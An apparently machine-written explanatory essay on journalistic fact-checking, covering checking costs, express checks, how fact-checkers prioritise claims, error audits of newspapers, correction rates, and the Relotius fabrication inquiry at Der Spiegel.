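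At the feature's overall rate, checking a 10,000-word report would take about 80 hours, or two working weeks, though an easy text would take less. Checkers in the Knight study earned an average of $27.76 an hour according to outlets and $34.27 according to checkers, so the work would have cost about $2,200 to $2,700 in 2018. If the report had fifty claims per thousand words, as the AI-written investment memos did, the checker would have roughly ten minutes for each.

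Some publications cap checking hours. A freelance checker told Borel and colleagues that at least two outlets did this, so on a complicated story either the checker's hourly rate or the quality of the check went down. Other outlets use one of two cheaper methods, an editor's sniff test or an express check.

### What a sniff test misses

A sniff test takes almost no time, and an editor can apply it to every sentence and to the argument as a whole. But an error that matches what the editor already believes will get through. Erin Biba, who fact-checked the Knight study, had earlier spent seven years as a checker at *Wired*. There, Biba corrected a claim that cows release most of their methane by farting, when they actually burp it. The mistake is so common that an editor has probably read it often enough for it to sound right.

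Misleading statistics can also pass a sniff test. The 2018 *Columbia Journalism Review* article gives the example of a treatment that cuts the risk of a disease by 50%. The figure may be accurate even if the treatment only reduces cases from two in 100 patients to one. The claim sounds plausible, but a reader who doesn't know the starting risk will overestimate the benefit. In the handbook, the freelance checker Michelle Harris recommends checking everything, "especially the things you think you know", which are the claims a sniff test misses.

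Results also depend on the editor. One editor told Borel and colleagues about cringing at articles in other sections of the same publication because it was obvious nobody had checked them. A knowledgeable editor can evidently spot some errors just by reading, but this editor's colleagues had let the same errors pass.

Several editors and journalists defended the newspaper model, saying that well-trained staff should be able to get the facts right without a separate checker. Many newspaper reporters have their own routines for rechecking a story line by line, so an editor who questions suspicious claims is adding a further check. Someone who skims an AI-written report for claims that sound odd is doing the editor's check without knowing whether there was an earlier one.

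### What an express check misses

*Mother Jones* gave news commentary what it called "express fact-checking" before putting it online. Maddie Oatman, who had been in charge of checking there, told *Columbia Journalism Review* that this covered names, numbers, titles and timelines. Legally sensitive stories got a more thorough check. An express system at one of the anonymous magazines also covered quotations and any figures the writer had calculated. Neither list included the trustworthiness of the sources, although an unreliable source can undermine a whole article. *Der Spiegel*'s half-hour online check does cover it, according to Digiday.

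Like *Der Spiegel*'s last-minute priorities, these lists favour facts that are quick to confirm. Some of these facts are important, such as whether "millions" should be "billions", which is on the handbook's checklist for reporters. But none of the lists includes claims like "the policy caused an improvement".

The best evidence of what this leaves out comes from an old study, published by Shapiro in 1990 and reported by Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin. Shapiro spent five weeks in 1986 and 1987 watching 13 checkers work on 15 stories at two newsmagazines and a sports magazine, then sorted the items the checkers stopped to check by objectivity. The subjective group included inferences from data, assertions without direct evidence and descriptions of what someone was thinking. The last column below combines Shapiro's percentages to show where the problems were.

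| Type of item | Number per 100 items checked | Share the checkers judged okay | Items not judged okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly objective | 16 | 80% | 3 |
| Relatively objective | 35 | 78% | 8 |
| Less objective | 24 | 53% | 11 |
| Subjective | 25 | 43% | 14 |

Of every 100 items, about 36 had a problem. Checking only the clearly objective items would have found three of those, and adding the relatively objective ones would have raised the total to 11, or about 30%. The other 70% of the problem items were in the two groups that express checks mostly leave out.

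These numbers come from only 15 stories, cover only the items at which checkers chose to stop, and rely on the checkers' own judgment of what was okay. A "problem" with a subjective item may often have been loose wording rather than a falsehood. The percentages also leave out how long each item took. An express check could still find more errors per hour if names and dates were fast enough to confirm, though those errors might be less serious.

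Shapiro also found that checkers kept looking at subjective items under heavy deadline pressure, when most magazine stories were written, edited and checked in the 48 hours before publication. Short deadlines alone therefore don't make a desk check only names and dates. The number and skill of its checkers also matter. Editors told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin that beginners check spellings and details but can overlook a story's underlying assumptions, which one editor called "macro facts". One magazine gave its interns only two hours of training in checking. At another, interns did the quick checks of urgent online stories, so such checks can fall to the people least likely to notice a problem that isn't on their list of things to check.

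Magazine editors answer the complaint that express checks concentrate on trivia by arguing that small errors damage readers' trust. Kate Murphy, deputy managing editor of *The Nation*, agrees with Jiayang Fan of *The New Yorker* that a misspelled name does this, and *The Nation* tells its interns that an embarrassing small error is as bad as a big one. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin cite newspaper research by Maier that partly supports this view, since it found that small errors in spelling, names and numbers added to the public's doubts about the press. They also cite a 2016 study in which many readers forgave minor errors once they saw a correction, although readers generally wanted the checking done before publication.

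A magazine depends on readers coming back, so it has good reason to protect its reputation by getting even small details right. Someone deciding whether to act on a single report has less reason to care about a misspelled name, unless it is a sign of more serious errors elsewhere. Murphy's imagined reader assumes that small errors are such a sign. None of these surveys or interviews tested that assumption, which would require comparing the number of serious errors in stories with and without trivial ones.

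## Interview studies of how political fact-checkers choose claims

Political fact-checkers pick single statements out of everything that politicians, newspapers and social media users have said that day, whereas magazine editors mostly decide how thoroughly to check a whole story. The fact-checkers' choice is closer to that of a reader who has several hundred claims and only an afternoon to check them. Several research teams have interviewed fact-checkers about how they choose, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has published a good deal about its own routine.

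### From a third of a million sentences to two fact checks a day

Full Fact's software gathers text from news sites, social media, podcasts and live television and splits it into sentences. Full Fact says the software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, a newsletter from the Poynter Institute, also puts the number above 300,000 a day. This total covers everyone who uses the software, including fact-checkers in other countries. For the British media alone, Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) reported 100,000 sentences a day. Most of those sentences contained no claim, and only 30% of the claims were checkable.

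The software labels each sentence by the type of claim it makes and drops the types that fact-checkers can't use, such as predictions. This cuts a third of a million sentences to tens of thousands, which means discarding at least 70%, though Full Fact doesn't give an exact share.

Staff also look for claims themselves. One person monitors senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews, and others take turns searching newspapers, websites and social media (Full Fact, 2025). Full Fact published just over 643 fact checks in 2025, or fewer than two a day (Full Fact, 2026). If the software still collected 100,000 British sentences a day, that would be about one fact check for every 57,000 sentences. The team isn't quite as selective as this suggests, because many sentences repeat the same claim and some of the fact checks are about pictures.

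People make the final choice, which Full Fact calls "not an exact science". They consider who made the claim and how many people heard it, so a false statement by the prime minister on national radio usually comes before one by a councillor on local radio. They also consider whether a claim has been repeated. Full Fact has seen politicians and journalists confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases well over 50 times, and each new instance takes little work because the research already exists. The team also weighs how much harm a claim could do, how wrong it is, whether anyone is likely to correct it, and whether recent fact checks have covered a range of sources and parties. Like any publisher, it also considers things such as whether the audience will want to read the result.

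### What fact-checkers say they look for

For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2024), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries for about an hour each. All 23 said they would prioritise misinformation that could cause physical harm, such as a rumour that provokes an attack or a false claim that puts people off a vaccine. Many also mentioned harm to society, for instance from false claims about elections. The overwhelming majority said they could not check everything they thought important.

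Few interviewees had a set method for choosing claims. They relied on their own judgment and on discussions with colleagues, often in chat groups, and sometimes took advice from someone more senior. They also weighed harm against practical considerations, preferring claims they could clearly refute in good time and putting off difficult ones. Some felt pressure to write as many fact checks as possible because social media platforms paid by the piece. Others felt pressure to choose subjects already in the headlines because those bring more visitors to the site.

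The finding that fact-checkers put harm first calls for some caution. Sehat and colleagues set out to confirm their impression that harm was the main factor, and they asked about it directly. A fact-checker asked that question is unlikely to say that harm doesn't matter much. The interviews are more convincing evidence that fact-checkers lack a set method, because that is less flattering to admit.

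*What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) compares what fact-checkers say with what they publish, using interviews with ten fact-checkers in Germany and Austria and an analysis of 9,189 claims that fact-checking articles linked to between 2019 and 2023. It draws on news value theory, which uses features such as timeliness, nearness and the prominence of the people involved to explain why some events become news. Easily measured features, above all a claim's reach, clearly affected whether fact-checkers checked it. Relevance, meaning how far a claim affects people personally, came up in team meetings, but nobody could quantify it. Fact-checkers checked much of the material from alternative media only if it had also appeared on social media, where they could count likes and shares.

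Magazine desks that are short of time tend to check names and dates because these are quick to confirm. Political fact-checkers seem to have a similar bias toward claims whose reach is quick to count. But the linked claims had all been chosen for checking, so without a list of rejected claims it is hard to say how much a large reach improved a claim's chance of being checked.

Fact-checkers may leave a false claim alone if it has reached few people, because a fact check could make it better known. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021. One news editor's three tests were spread, severity and amplification, meaning the risk of publicising the claim. The news organisation worked for months on an article about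 ivermectin, a drug that some people took against COVID-19, but considered it worth publishing only once people were rushing to buy the drug.

Two other claims in the same interviews show that the more widely heard claim can be the less harmful one. The host of a national television programme and another speaker on it said that 90% of people in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated, when the true figure was about 36%. The error supported sound advice to get vaccinated, so it probably did little harm, but a fact-checker chose to check it because so many people had heard it. The second claim, in a magazine article by a well-known author, was that vaccines couldn't stop the virus spreading. Fewer people would read it, and it was true in the narrow sense that vaccination doesn't prevent every infection. But the author used data to argue that vaccination made no difference to the spread, and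 a reader who believed this could be seriously harmed.

American fact-checkers also skip claims that are too obviously false. Haas's *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated* describes how three leading desks worked in 2018. Glenn Kessler of the *Washington Post* said that many false statements weren't worth a full fact check because a single tweet could debunk them. The *Post* instead put those by President Trump in a database, which had reached 6,420 false or misleading statements in 649 days, about ten a day.

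Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, gave 16 professional fact-checkers a tool for weighing such considerations against each other. Software scored each claim on whether it was verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful and of interest to the public. Participants could use sliders to give any of these criteria more weight, which reordered the list of claims. They could also describe other filters in ordinary language for a language model to apply.

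Liu and colleagues found that the fact-checkers followed an unstated hierarchy, putting some factors ahead of others. A fact-checker who puts verifiability first would immediately drop a fascinating claim that nobody could verify, whereas a weighted total of the factors could rank that claim above a duller, verifiable one.

### A test for harm in three questions

Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, has tried to make judgments about harm more systematic. The method in *Fact-checking what matters* grew out of his study of 250 false or misleading claims, which compared those that had led to harm with similar ones that hadn't. He counts as harm only effects that others can verify, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or damage to a business, so a false belief or a passing emotion isn't enough by itself.

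Fact-checkers who use the method first need evidence that claims of this kind have caused such harm before. They then look at the case in front of them and ask three questions in order:

1. Would people who believed the claim misunderstand something important? A news report that names the wrong type of plane can still give a correct idea of a crash.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? One believer was enough for the attack on a Washington pizza restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but an effective boycott needs thousands. Without direct evidence of belief, fact-checkers consider whether the claim is plausible, easy to take in, familiar, emotionally charged and from a source that people trust.
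3. Do the believers have the means and the motive to act on it, either now or later if they keep hearing it?

The table applies these questions to three claims about the street closures in Eastmere, the imaginary town from the first section. In this example, the closures actually began in 2021 and injuries to children fell by 4%.

| | A local newspaper says the streets closed in 2020 | A post in a parents' group says ambulances can't enter the closed streets, so parents should drive injured children to hospital | A guest on national radio says the closures cut injuries by 40% |
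|---|---|---|---|
| Important misunderstanding? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enough believers? | No need to ask | Yes, one parent is enough | Many listeners, but wasted public money would require councillors to believe it |
| Means and motive to act? | No need to ask | Yes, as soon as a child is hurt | Not yet, but possibly if councils keep hearing it |
| Priority | None | First | Second |

The radio claim has by far the largest audience, yet it ranks below a post that a few hundred people might see. But if the same 40% figure appears in a report for a councillor who will vote on street closures tomorrow, it becomes urgent even with only one reader, because that reader has the power and a reason to act on it. A claim's priority therefore depends on who is reading it and what they are about to do.

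Some claims do harm even if nobody believes them. Cunliffe-Jones found this in cases where officials had used false numbers in a bureaucratic procedure. Something similar could happen if a council clerk copied the 40% into a funding application.

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying the method since 2024. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports favourably on a six-month trial, and quotes researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied it and thought it could help direct limited resources to the most urgent claims. CAMRI is a research institute at the University of Westminster, where Cunliffe-Jones developed the method. He acknowledges that it is hard to get consistent answers from different people, and that independent researchers still need to compare the predictions with what happened.

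Sehat and colleagues' own questionnaire is looser. It has five headings:

- damage to trust within a society
- how directly a claim prompts action
- how believable it is
- how likely it is to spread
- whether it exploits people's fears or weaknesses

More "yes" answers suggest more urgency, but there is no threshold or overall score. For example, Sehat and colleagues compare a post saying that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine can't get pregnant with a politician's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Either could spread widely, but the first may be more believable and the second more damaging to trust in elections. The questionnaire leaves each desk to decide which matters more, which is the hardest part of the decision.

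### How software ranks claims

In 2019 Full Fact's engineers further trained BERT, Google's language model, on sentences that people had labelled. It sorts claims into types, such as statements about quantities, cause and effect, or the future. This first sorting is about whether anyone could check a sentence, and has little to do with whether it is wrong.

The software then sorts the remaining claims by topic and compares them with claims that Full Fact has already checked. In 2021 this comparison found at most ten repeats a day among 100,000 sentences. Nyariki reports that newer generative models also use Cunliffe-Jones's research to estimate each claim's potential harm, based on how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. Users can see the claims rated most harmful first, but they still decide what to investigate.

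Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that its staff ask generative models only questions answerable from the text itself, such as whether two claims mean the same thing. They never ask whether a claim is true, because they don't think any model can reliably tell. They have seen models get this wrong, as in November 2025, when both the chatbot Grok and Google's image search treated fake pictures of a train attack at Huntingdon as real.

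This policy is hard to reconcile with a harm score that includes how wrong a claim is, since that requires an estimate of the truth. A rough estimate may be good enough to decide which claim a person looks at next, because that person will find out if it was mistaken. Using it to skip a claim is much more dangerous, because nobody will then discover the mistake.

Logically Facts, a fact-checking company, has published an explicit formula for ranking videos:

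Urgency = Relevance + Novelty + Recency

Relevance = Claims Detected + Harm

Suppose each of the four components runs from 0 to 1. An old, familiar video full of dangerous claims might score 0.9 for claims, 0.9 for harm, 0.1 for novelty and 0.1 for recency, for a total of 2.0. A new video full of harmless claims could score 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8, and would rank above it. The company may well scale the components to avoid this, but any simple sum allows high scores on minor considerations to outweigh a low score on the main one. A fact-checker who reviewed Sehat and colleagues' questionnaire warned them against adding up its headings for much the same reason.

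There is little evidence of how closely such rankings match the choices of experienced fact-checkers. Full Fact said in 2021 that its software had increased the number of claims it detected a thousandfold, but this measures only volume. In CheckThat!, a well-known research competition, programs try to reproduce the labels human annotators gave to claims. Liu and colleagues point out that it isn't clear why the organisers chose those labels or how fact-checkers use them in practice, so a program could do well in the competition and still rank claims differently from an editor.

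Fact-checkers have been sceptical of tools that prioritise claims. Another of Sehat and colleagues' reviewers, from South Africa, said that existing tools "perform extremely poorly at prioritizing false claims". Others complained that they couldn't tell how Meta's tool, which ranked Facebook and Instagram posts for checking, combined popularity with user reports. Most of these complaints predate the generative models that now score harm, and the newer tools are probably better.

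### Whether different desks agree

Eugene Kiely, the executive director of FactCheck.org, told Haas it was "eerie" how often FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column checked the same statement. If two desks each picked ten statements a day at random from a thousand, they would share one only about one day in ten. But all three desks followed the president's statements closely, looked for claims about policies in the news and avoided opinions and predictions. Desks with such similar rules will often choose the same statements, whether or not those are the most important ones. Kiely's impression may exaggerate the overlap, because a match is more memorable than a day when everyone checked something different.

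The three desks could also agree on verdicts. When Trump blamed California's wildfires on poor forest management in November 2018, each desk separately concluded that he was wrong. That case was fairly clear, but two careful checkers could plausibly give different verdicts on the television claim about unvaccinated patients if one stressed its incorrect number and the other its sound advice. Desks also gather evidence differently. Procter and colleagues found that Full Fact mostly compared claims with documents, while the news organisation almost always quoted outside experts to protect its reputation for impartiality.

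To measure agreement properly, researchers would need to give several desks the same list of claims, including dull ones, and record which claims each desk chose to check and what it concluded. The *Post* could no longer take part, because it dropped the Fact Checker column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, according to *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026).

Critics say the choice of claims is politically biased. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has accused fact-checkers of bias, and Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Full Fact's chief executive "absolutely refutes" the charge, according to Press Gazette's *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*.

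Kiely told Haas more specifically that Republicans made more statements because they had more seats in Congress. In 2010, Kiely said, FactCheck.org had probably written more about Democratic advertisements because the Democrats were making wild claims to keep control of the House. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle the matter, because critics distrust fact-checkers' judgment of which party's claims are wildest.

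Both sides can misread the totals of published verdicts. Suppose that two parties each make 1,000 checkable statements, and 100 of each party's statements are false. If a desk investigates 60 suspicious statements from one party and 30 from the other, and two-thirds of each group turn out to be false, it will publish 40 verdicts of "false" against the first party and 20 against the second, although the two are equally inaccurate. Choosing the same number from each party wouldn't solve the problem, since it could make a careless party look as accurate as a careful one. FactCheck.org's totals are an even weaker measure of accuracy, because it doesn't publish checks of statements that turn out to be true. Similarly, if a reader checks the ten most suspicious claims in a report and finds four errors, it doesn't follow that 40% of the report is wrong.

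A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, objects to an August 2025 headline in which FactCheck.org said there was "no evidence" for Trump's claims of rigged job figures. It argues that nobody could prove this, because nobody can search all the information in the world. That is literally true, but most readers would understand the headline to mean that Trump had offered no evidence and the checkers had found none. The distinction is still useful when marking up a document, because "I found no support for this" is a weaker result than "this is false". AEI also complains that a verdict of "misleading" rested on one economist's remark and vague references to other experts, and this objection is harder to answer.

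### Claims that nobody vouches for

When Full Fact publishes two fact checks in a day, it vouches only for those two. Its readers don't assume that a politician's other statements are true just because Full Fact didn't mention them. But the reader of a report relies on all of it, including the sentences that nobody has checked.

Some of the fact-checkers' criteria also don't work within a single document. Every claim in it has the same author and the same readers, so prominence and reach can't be used to rank them. The rule against checking opinions, predictions and vague statements causes a bigger problem. The rule suits a desk, which can always find a better claim elsewhere, but a report's recommendations often depend on a cost forecast or a vague assurance, such as that parents welcomed a change. A reader who skips these statements as uncheckable may still act on them.

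Political fact-checkers succeed whenever they correct a false claim that matters. If a report contains 300 claims and 15 are false, a desk that finds five of them has five good stories, but the reader still has a report with ten false claims. Starting with the claims that would do the most harm if false makes it more likely that those ten are minor, provided the reader can identify such claims before knowing which ones are false.

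## Audits of the errors that reach print

A newspaper can't count the errors that get past its checks by searching its own files, so researchers send each article to someone it quotes or describes and ask that person to mark anything wrong. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota pioneered this method in 1936 with 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies. Of the 591 that came back, 46% contained an error. Stray's blog post on measuring news accuracy lists seven later American audits that used roughly the same method, with error rates between 41% and 61%.

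### Errors in three stories out of five

The 61% comes from the largest of these audits, which Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published in 2005. Researchers collected 4,800 signed stories from 14 American newspapers and sent each to one of its main sources, with a list of error types to tick and a scale for rating the seriousness of each error. The 3,287 people who replied found an average of 1.36 errors per story. People with a complaint may have been more likely to reply, but even if everyone who didn't reply had found no errors, 42% of the stories would have contained at least one.

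It is less clear that newspapers were getting worse. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) concluded that they were by comparing Maier's 61% with Charnley's 46%. But an audit of two West Coast papers had already found errors in 60% of stories in 1968, and the audits covered different papers in different towns. The article also described Maier's 61% as the share of stories with factual inaccuracies, but that figure includes complaints about emphasis and omissions. In his audit, 48% of stories had at least one factual error.

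Neither percentage means that half of what newspapers print is wrong. A 600-word story with as many claims per word as the AI-written investment memos would contain about 30 claims, so 1.36 errors would be fewer than one claim in twenty.

The share of stories with an error also rises with length. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, audited the two daily papers in San Jose and found that sources reported errors in 40% of stories under ten column inches and 63% of those over twenty. Length alone is enough to explain the difference. Two short stories printed end to end would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and ten would have more than a 99% chance. For a report of several thousand words, it is therefore more useful to ask how many errors it contains and how much they matter than whether it contains any.

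A reporter's experience, by contrast, made no difference to the number of errors that sources found in San Jose. The finding comes from only one newsroom, but it gives some reason to doubt the common practice of checking trusted writers less.

### The commonest kinds of error

Auditors distinguish objective errors, such as a wrong name, from subjective ones, where a story is technically correct but misleading. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) used both categories to repeat the American audit with 1,000 articles from five Swiss papers and 1,000 from five Italian ones. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of the stories they returned. The Italian figure was 52%, but it is only weak evidence because just 154 people replied.

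The table compares the American and Swiss results. Severity runs from 1 for a minor error to 7 for a major one.

| Type of error | US stories | Severity | Swiss stories | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | | | | |
| Misquotation | 21% | 3.0 | 27% | 2.5 |
| Wrong headline | 15% | 3.1 | 27% | 2.4 |
| Wrong numbers | 13% | 2.8 | 12% | 2.6 |
| Misspelling | 10% | 1.9 | 13% | 1.7 |
| Wrong job title | 9% | 2.6 | 12% | 2.7 |
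| Wrong name | 3% | 3.1 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Wrong time, date, place, address or age (each) | 1–3% | 2.6–3.3 | 3–4% | 2.2–3.3 |
| **Subjective** | | | | |
| Essential information missing | 28% | 3.0 | 35% | 2.7 |
| Distorted quotations | 21% | 2.9 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Sensationalised story | 18% | 3.2 | 21% | 2.7 |
| Misleading numbers | 13% | 3.1 | 14% | 2.7 |
| Understated story | 11% | 2.9 | 5% | 2.0 |

The people these errors concerned rated most of them as mild, with averages below the middle of the scale. The most common complaint in both countries was that the story left out something essential, which a line-by-line check is likely to miss.

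An express check would have covered only a small share of the errors that sources reported. For every 100 American stories, sources ticked about 172 error boxes. Only 29 were for names, numbers, job titles, times or dates, roughly what *Mother Jones*'s express check covered. Adding quotations would bring the total to 50. The comparison is a little unfair to express checks, because copy editors had probably corrected many names and dates before these stories appeared.

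An editor at *The Nation* thought readers would assume that small errors are a sign of serious ones. The Swiss results offer some support for that assumption, since papers with fewer factual errors tended to have less serious ones. But the comparison covers just five papers, whose error rates ranged only from 57% to 63%, and an annoyed source might both report more errors and rate each one as more serious.

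Sources still trusted the papers fairly well despite the errors. Swiss sources found more errors than American ones, yet gave their papers a higher average credibility score, 5.5 out of 7 against 5.1. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that the Swiss may be stricter about small mistakes, but even if they are, sources' trust in a paper doesn't necessarily mean it is accurate.

### When reporters and sources disagree

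The people in a story often have an interest in how it describes them. In the American audit, more than a third of them were government officials and about a fifth were from business. In an earlier audit, sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally.

Tillinghast tested the sources' judgment by showing their complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories. The sources had listed 200 errors in 270 stories, not counting errors in headlines. The reporters disputed 78% of them. They admitted almost half of the objective errors, but only 5% of the subjective ones, such as omissions and distorted emphasis. By the reporters' account, there were only about 44 errors, in at most 16% of the stories.

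Reporters have reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints, while younger reporters accepted only 14%. Tillinghast takes this as a sign that there were more errors than reporters admitted.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a fact. Tillinghast classed misquotations as subjective after finding that the complaints were mostly about judgment. Maier classed them as objective, and they were the most frequent objective error in the American audit, followed by wrong headlines, which are also hard to classify. Without those two types, the share of American stories with an objective error would be between 13% and 45%. The lower figure assumes that the remaining types all occurred in the same stories, and the upper one that they never occurred together.

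Researchers can check stories themselves instead of relying on sources to report errors. In a 2009 Irish study described by Porlezza and colleagues, researchers checked 54 newspaper items and found only 25 free of errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that sources don't greatly exaggerate how often stories contain errors.

Sources also miss errors. Each source knows only part of the story. A transport official in Eastmere could correct the number of closed streets but might not know whether nine other towns had copied the scheme. People are also unlikely to notice or admit their own mistakes. Sources in the American audit said they had misinformed the reporter in about 1% of the stories with errors. But a 2002 study of German news agencies found that most of the factual errors in their reports based on press releases were already in the releases. An audit that asked the people who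 wrote those releases to look for errors would probably miss most of them.

### How few errors lead to a correction

Newspapers correct very few of the errors that sources find. Maier's follow-up study of audited stories from ten newspapers, which Slate reported in 2007, covered 1,220 stories in which sources had found 2,615 factual errors. The newspapers published corrections to 23 of those stories, or just under 2%, and none corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. If each correction dealt with a single error, the newspapers corrected 0.9% of the errors.

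Only 130 sources, about one in nine of those who had found an error, said they had asked for a correction, and those requests led to only four corrections. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), Maier concluded that inviting readers to report errors and printing corrections in a regular place was not enough.

A long corrections column can be a good sign. The *New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. *Slate* attributes the rise to the paper's efforts to get readers to report mistakes by email and toll-free phone line, which is more plausible than a ninefold increase in errors.

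Fact-checking organisations show the same problem on a larger scale. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the websites of all 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose code requires them to correct every known mistake except typing and grammar errors. It found 1,555 corrections published between November 2013 and October 2025. More than half of the organisations had published fewer than ten, or none at all.

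To find out what the corrections were about, the researchers coded a random 299 of the 490 published since the start of 2024:

- 171 updated or added facts without changing the conclusion
- 64 fixed typing errors or style
- 56, or 19%, changed the verdict or the method behind it

The other eight don't fit any of these groups. About a quarter of the corrections came more than a week after the original fact check, when many of its readers would no longer have been following the story.

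CORRECTIV in Germany published about one correction for every ten fact checks, while Maldita in Spain published three for more than 10,000. Brautović and colleagues say their results measure how open organisations are about corrections, not how many errors they make, so the difference doesn't show that CORRECTIV makes over 300 times as many mistakes.

Across 62 organisations, the published totals come to about one correction per 100 fact checks. Maier's ten newspapers had almost the same rate, with 23 corrections among roughly 2,500 stories that sources had reviewed, though the sources had found factual errors in about half of those stories. A correction rate of 1% is therefore almost useless as a measure of accuracy, since a very careful organisation and a fairly careless one could both have it.

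### The 1,153 changes in one issue of *Der Spiegel*

Counting the errors that checkers catch before publication doesn't depend on complaints. A 2008 University of Hamburg thesis counted 1,153 corrections in one issue of *Der Spiegel*, and Janssen was still citing the number to Digiday in 2017.

The changes reported in the 2010 Hamburg conference volume addressed 559 errors and 400 imprecise statements, as well as spelling and style. About half of the changes corrected an error, a third made a statement more exact, and a sixth concerned language. More than 85% of the errors and imprecise statements were rated relevant or very relevant, but the volume doesn't specify who rated them or how. A wrong job title might count as relevant, so the figure doesn't mean that hundreds of mistakes would have misled readers about something important.

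The magazine's editors rejected about one in eight of the checkers' roughly 1,400 proposed changes, so either the checkers were sometimes wrong or the magazine printed some errors the checkers had flagged.

The department's picture checkers find serious errors less often. They look at about 250 photographs per issue, investigate 20 to 30 further, and have two or three replaced.

None of these counts gives a detection rate. If the text checkers caught 559 errors and missed 20, they found 97% of them, but if they missed another 559, they found only half. Sending the printed issue to the people in its stories would have given at least a rough idea of how many errors remained.

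### Checked and unchecked copy

The most direct test of a desk would be to compare the errors in stories it has checked with those in similar stories it hasn't. There seems to be no published study that does this. Weiß (2010), in *Fact-Checking in deutschen Printredaktionen*, interviewed ten German checkers and called their work largely a blank spot in journalism research. In an essay for the conference volume, Weiß listed some of the things that nobody knew:

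- what happens to the content when a publication stops checking
- which errors get past the checkers, and which ones they introduce
- whether writers become careless because they know that somebody will check their work

If writers become careless because they rely on checkers, some of the 559 errors in that issue of *Der Spiegel* would not have been made without the magazine's checking department.

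The checkers Weiß interviewed accepted a statement as correct if it was unlikely to provoke an objection. A desk could meet that standard and still let many errors through, because sources who find mistakes seldom complain.

Researchers have had plenty of unchecked copy to study. According to the conference volume, only six of 259 German newsrooms in a 2006 survey had a fact-checking department. *Time* and *Newsweek* cut back their checking in 1996 and relied more on writers to check their own stories, so researchers could have compared the same magazines before and after the change. A book passage quoted by Poynter (2012) says the change weakened quality control, but this is an opinion, not a count of errors. The book also said that *Newsweek* had got rid of its checkers, when some had stayed.

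Comparing a magazine that has checkers with a newspaper that doesn't would prove little, because the magazine probably also has more time and more editors. Sarah Smith, who used to run the research department at the *New York Times Magazine*, told the Hamburg conference that there was no "firm line of accuracy" between checked and unchecked stories. Smith said that in a normal editing process, several people read a story before publication, and each brings some scepticism and knowledge.

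*Der Spiegel*'s checkers can fairly claim to remove hundreds of errors from an issue, many of which would otherwise have reached readers. But without a comparison of checked and unchecked copy, nobody knows whether a separate checker improves a story more than the writer would by spending the same time on it.

A newsroom could learn a good deal about its own accuracy with modest effort. Stray suggests that one publishing 1,000 stories a month could check two a day after publication, which would estimate its monthly error rate to within about 12 percentage points (Stray says 10). To measure how much checking reduces errors, the newsroom could have checkers review a random half of the short online items it now leaves unchecked, then send all the items to their sources after publication and ask about errors. If checking cut the share of items with errors from 50% to 30%, about 100 replies for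 each half would usually be enough to show it.

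## Inquiries into fabricated stories that passed the desk

A researcher can't audit a story by sending it to its sources if the writer made them up. Most evidence about such stories comes from inquiries held after somebody has exposed them. The fullest is *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of a commission that Der Spiegel set up after announcing in December 2018 that its reporter Claas Relotius had falsified articles. Relotius had written or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, and had won about 40 journalism prizes. Three years later, Fehrle, one of the three commissioners, wrote in *The shock* that almost all of Relotius's texts were incorrect or completely false.

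The commission could question staff freely, but Relotius refused to talk to it. Two of its members worked for *Der Spiegel*, and one of them, Clemens Höges, had advised the incoming editor on the evidence while the affair was still secret. Nowak and Altmeppen (2020), who analysed press coverage of the case, found that the magazine placed much of the responsibility on Relotius. The commission did too, but it also strongly criticised the magazine's editors and checkers, which makes its account of their failures easier to believe.

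### Telling the checker where to look

*Der Spiegel*'s checkers worked mainly from documents. A spokesman said their process did not include contacting the people in an article, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019). *The New Yorker*'s checkers try to phone everyone.

Relotius drew his checkers' attention to side issues. He would ask a checker to look again at one passage because he was unsure of it, and add that another didn't need checking because he had it from the local police. When nothing could confirm a detail, or when sources conflicted, he said he had seen it himself or had read the files there. At *The Atlantic*, Rolzhausen asks what the author is most worried about and uses the answer to decide where to check hardest. Relotius volunteered answers to that question, and they directed checkers away from the details he had invented.

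Stephen Glass, who made up stories for the *New Republic* in the 1990s, told his fact-checkers that his unnamed sources would "freak out" if anyone called them, according to WNYC Studios' *Check Yourself*.

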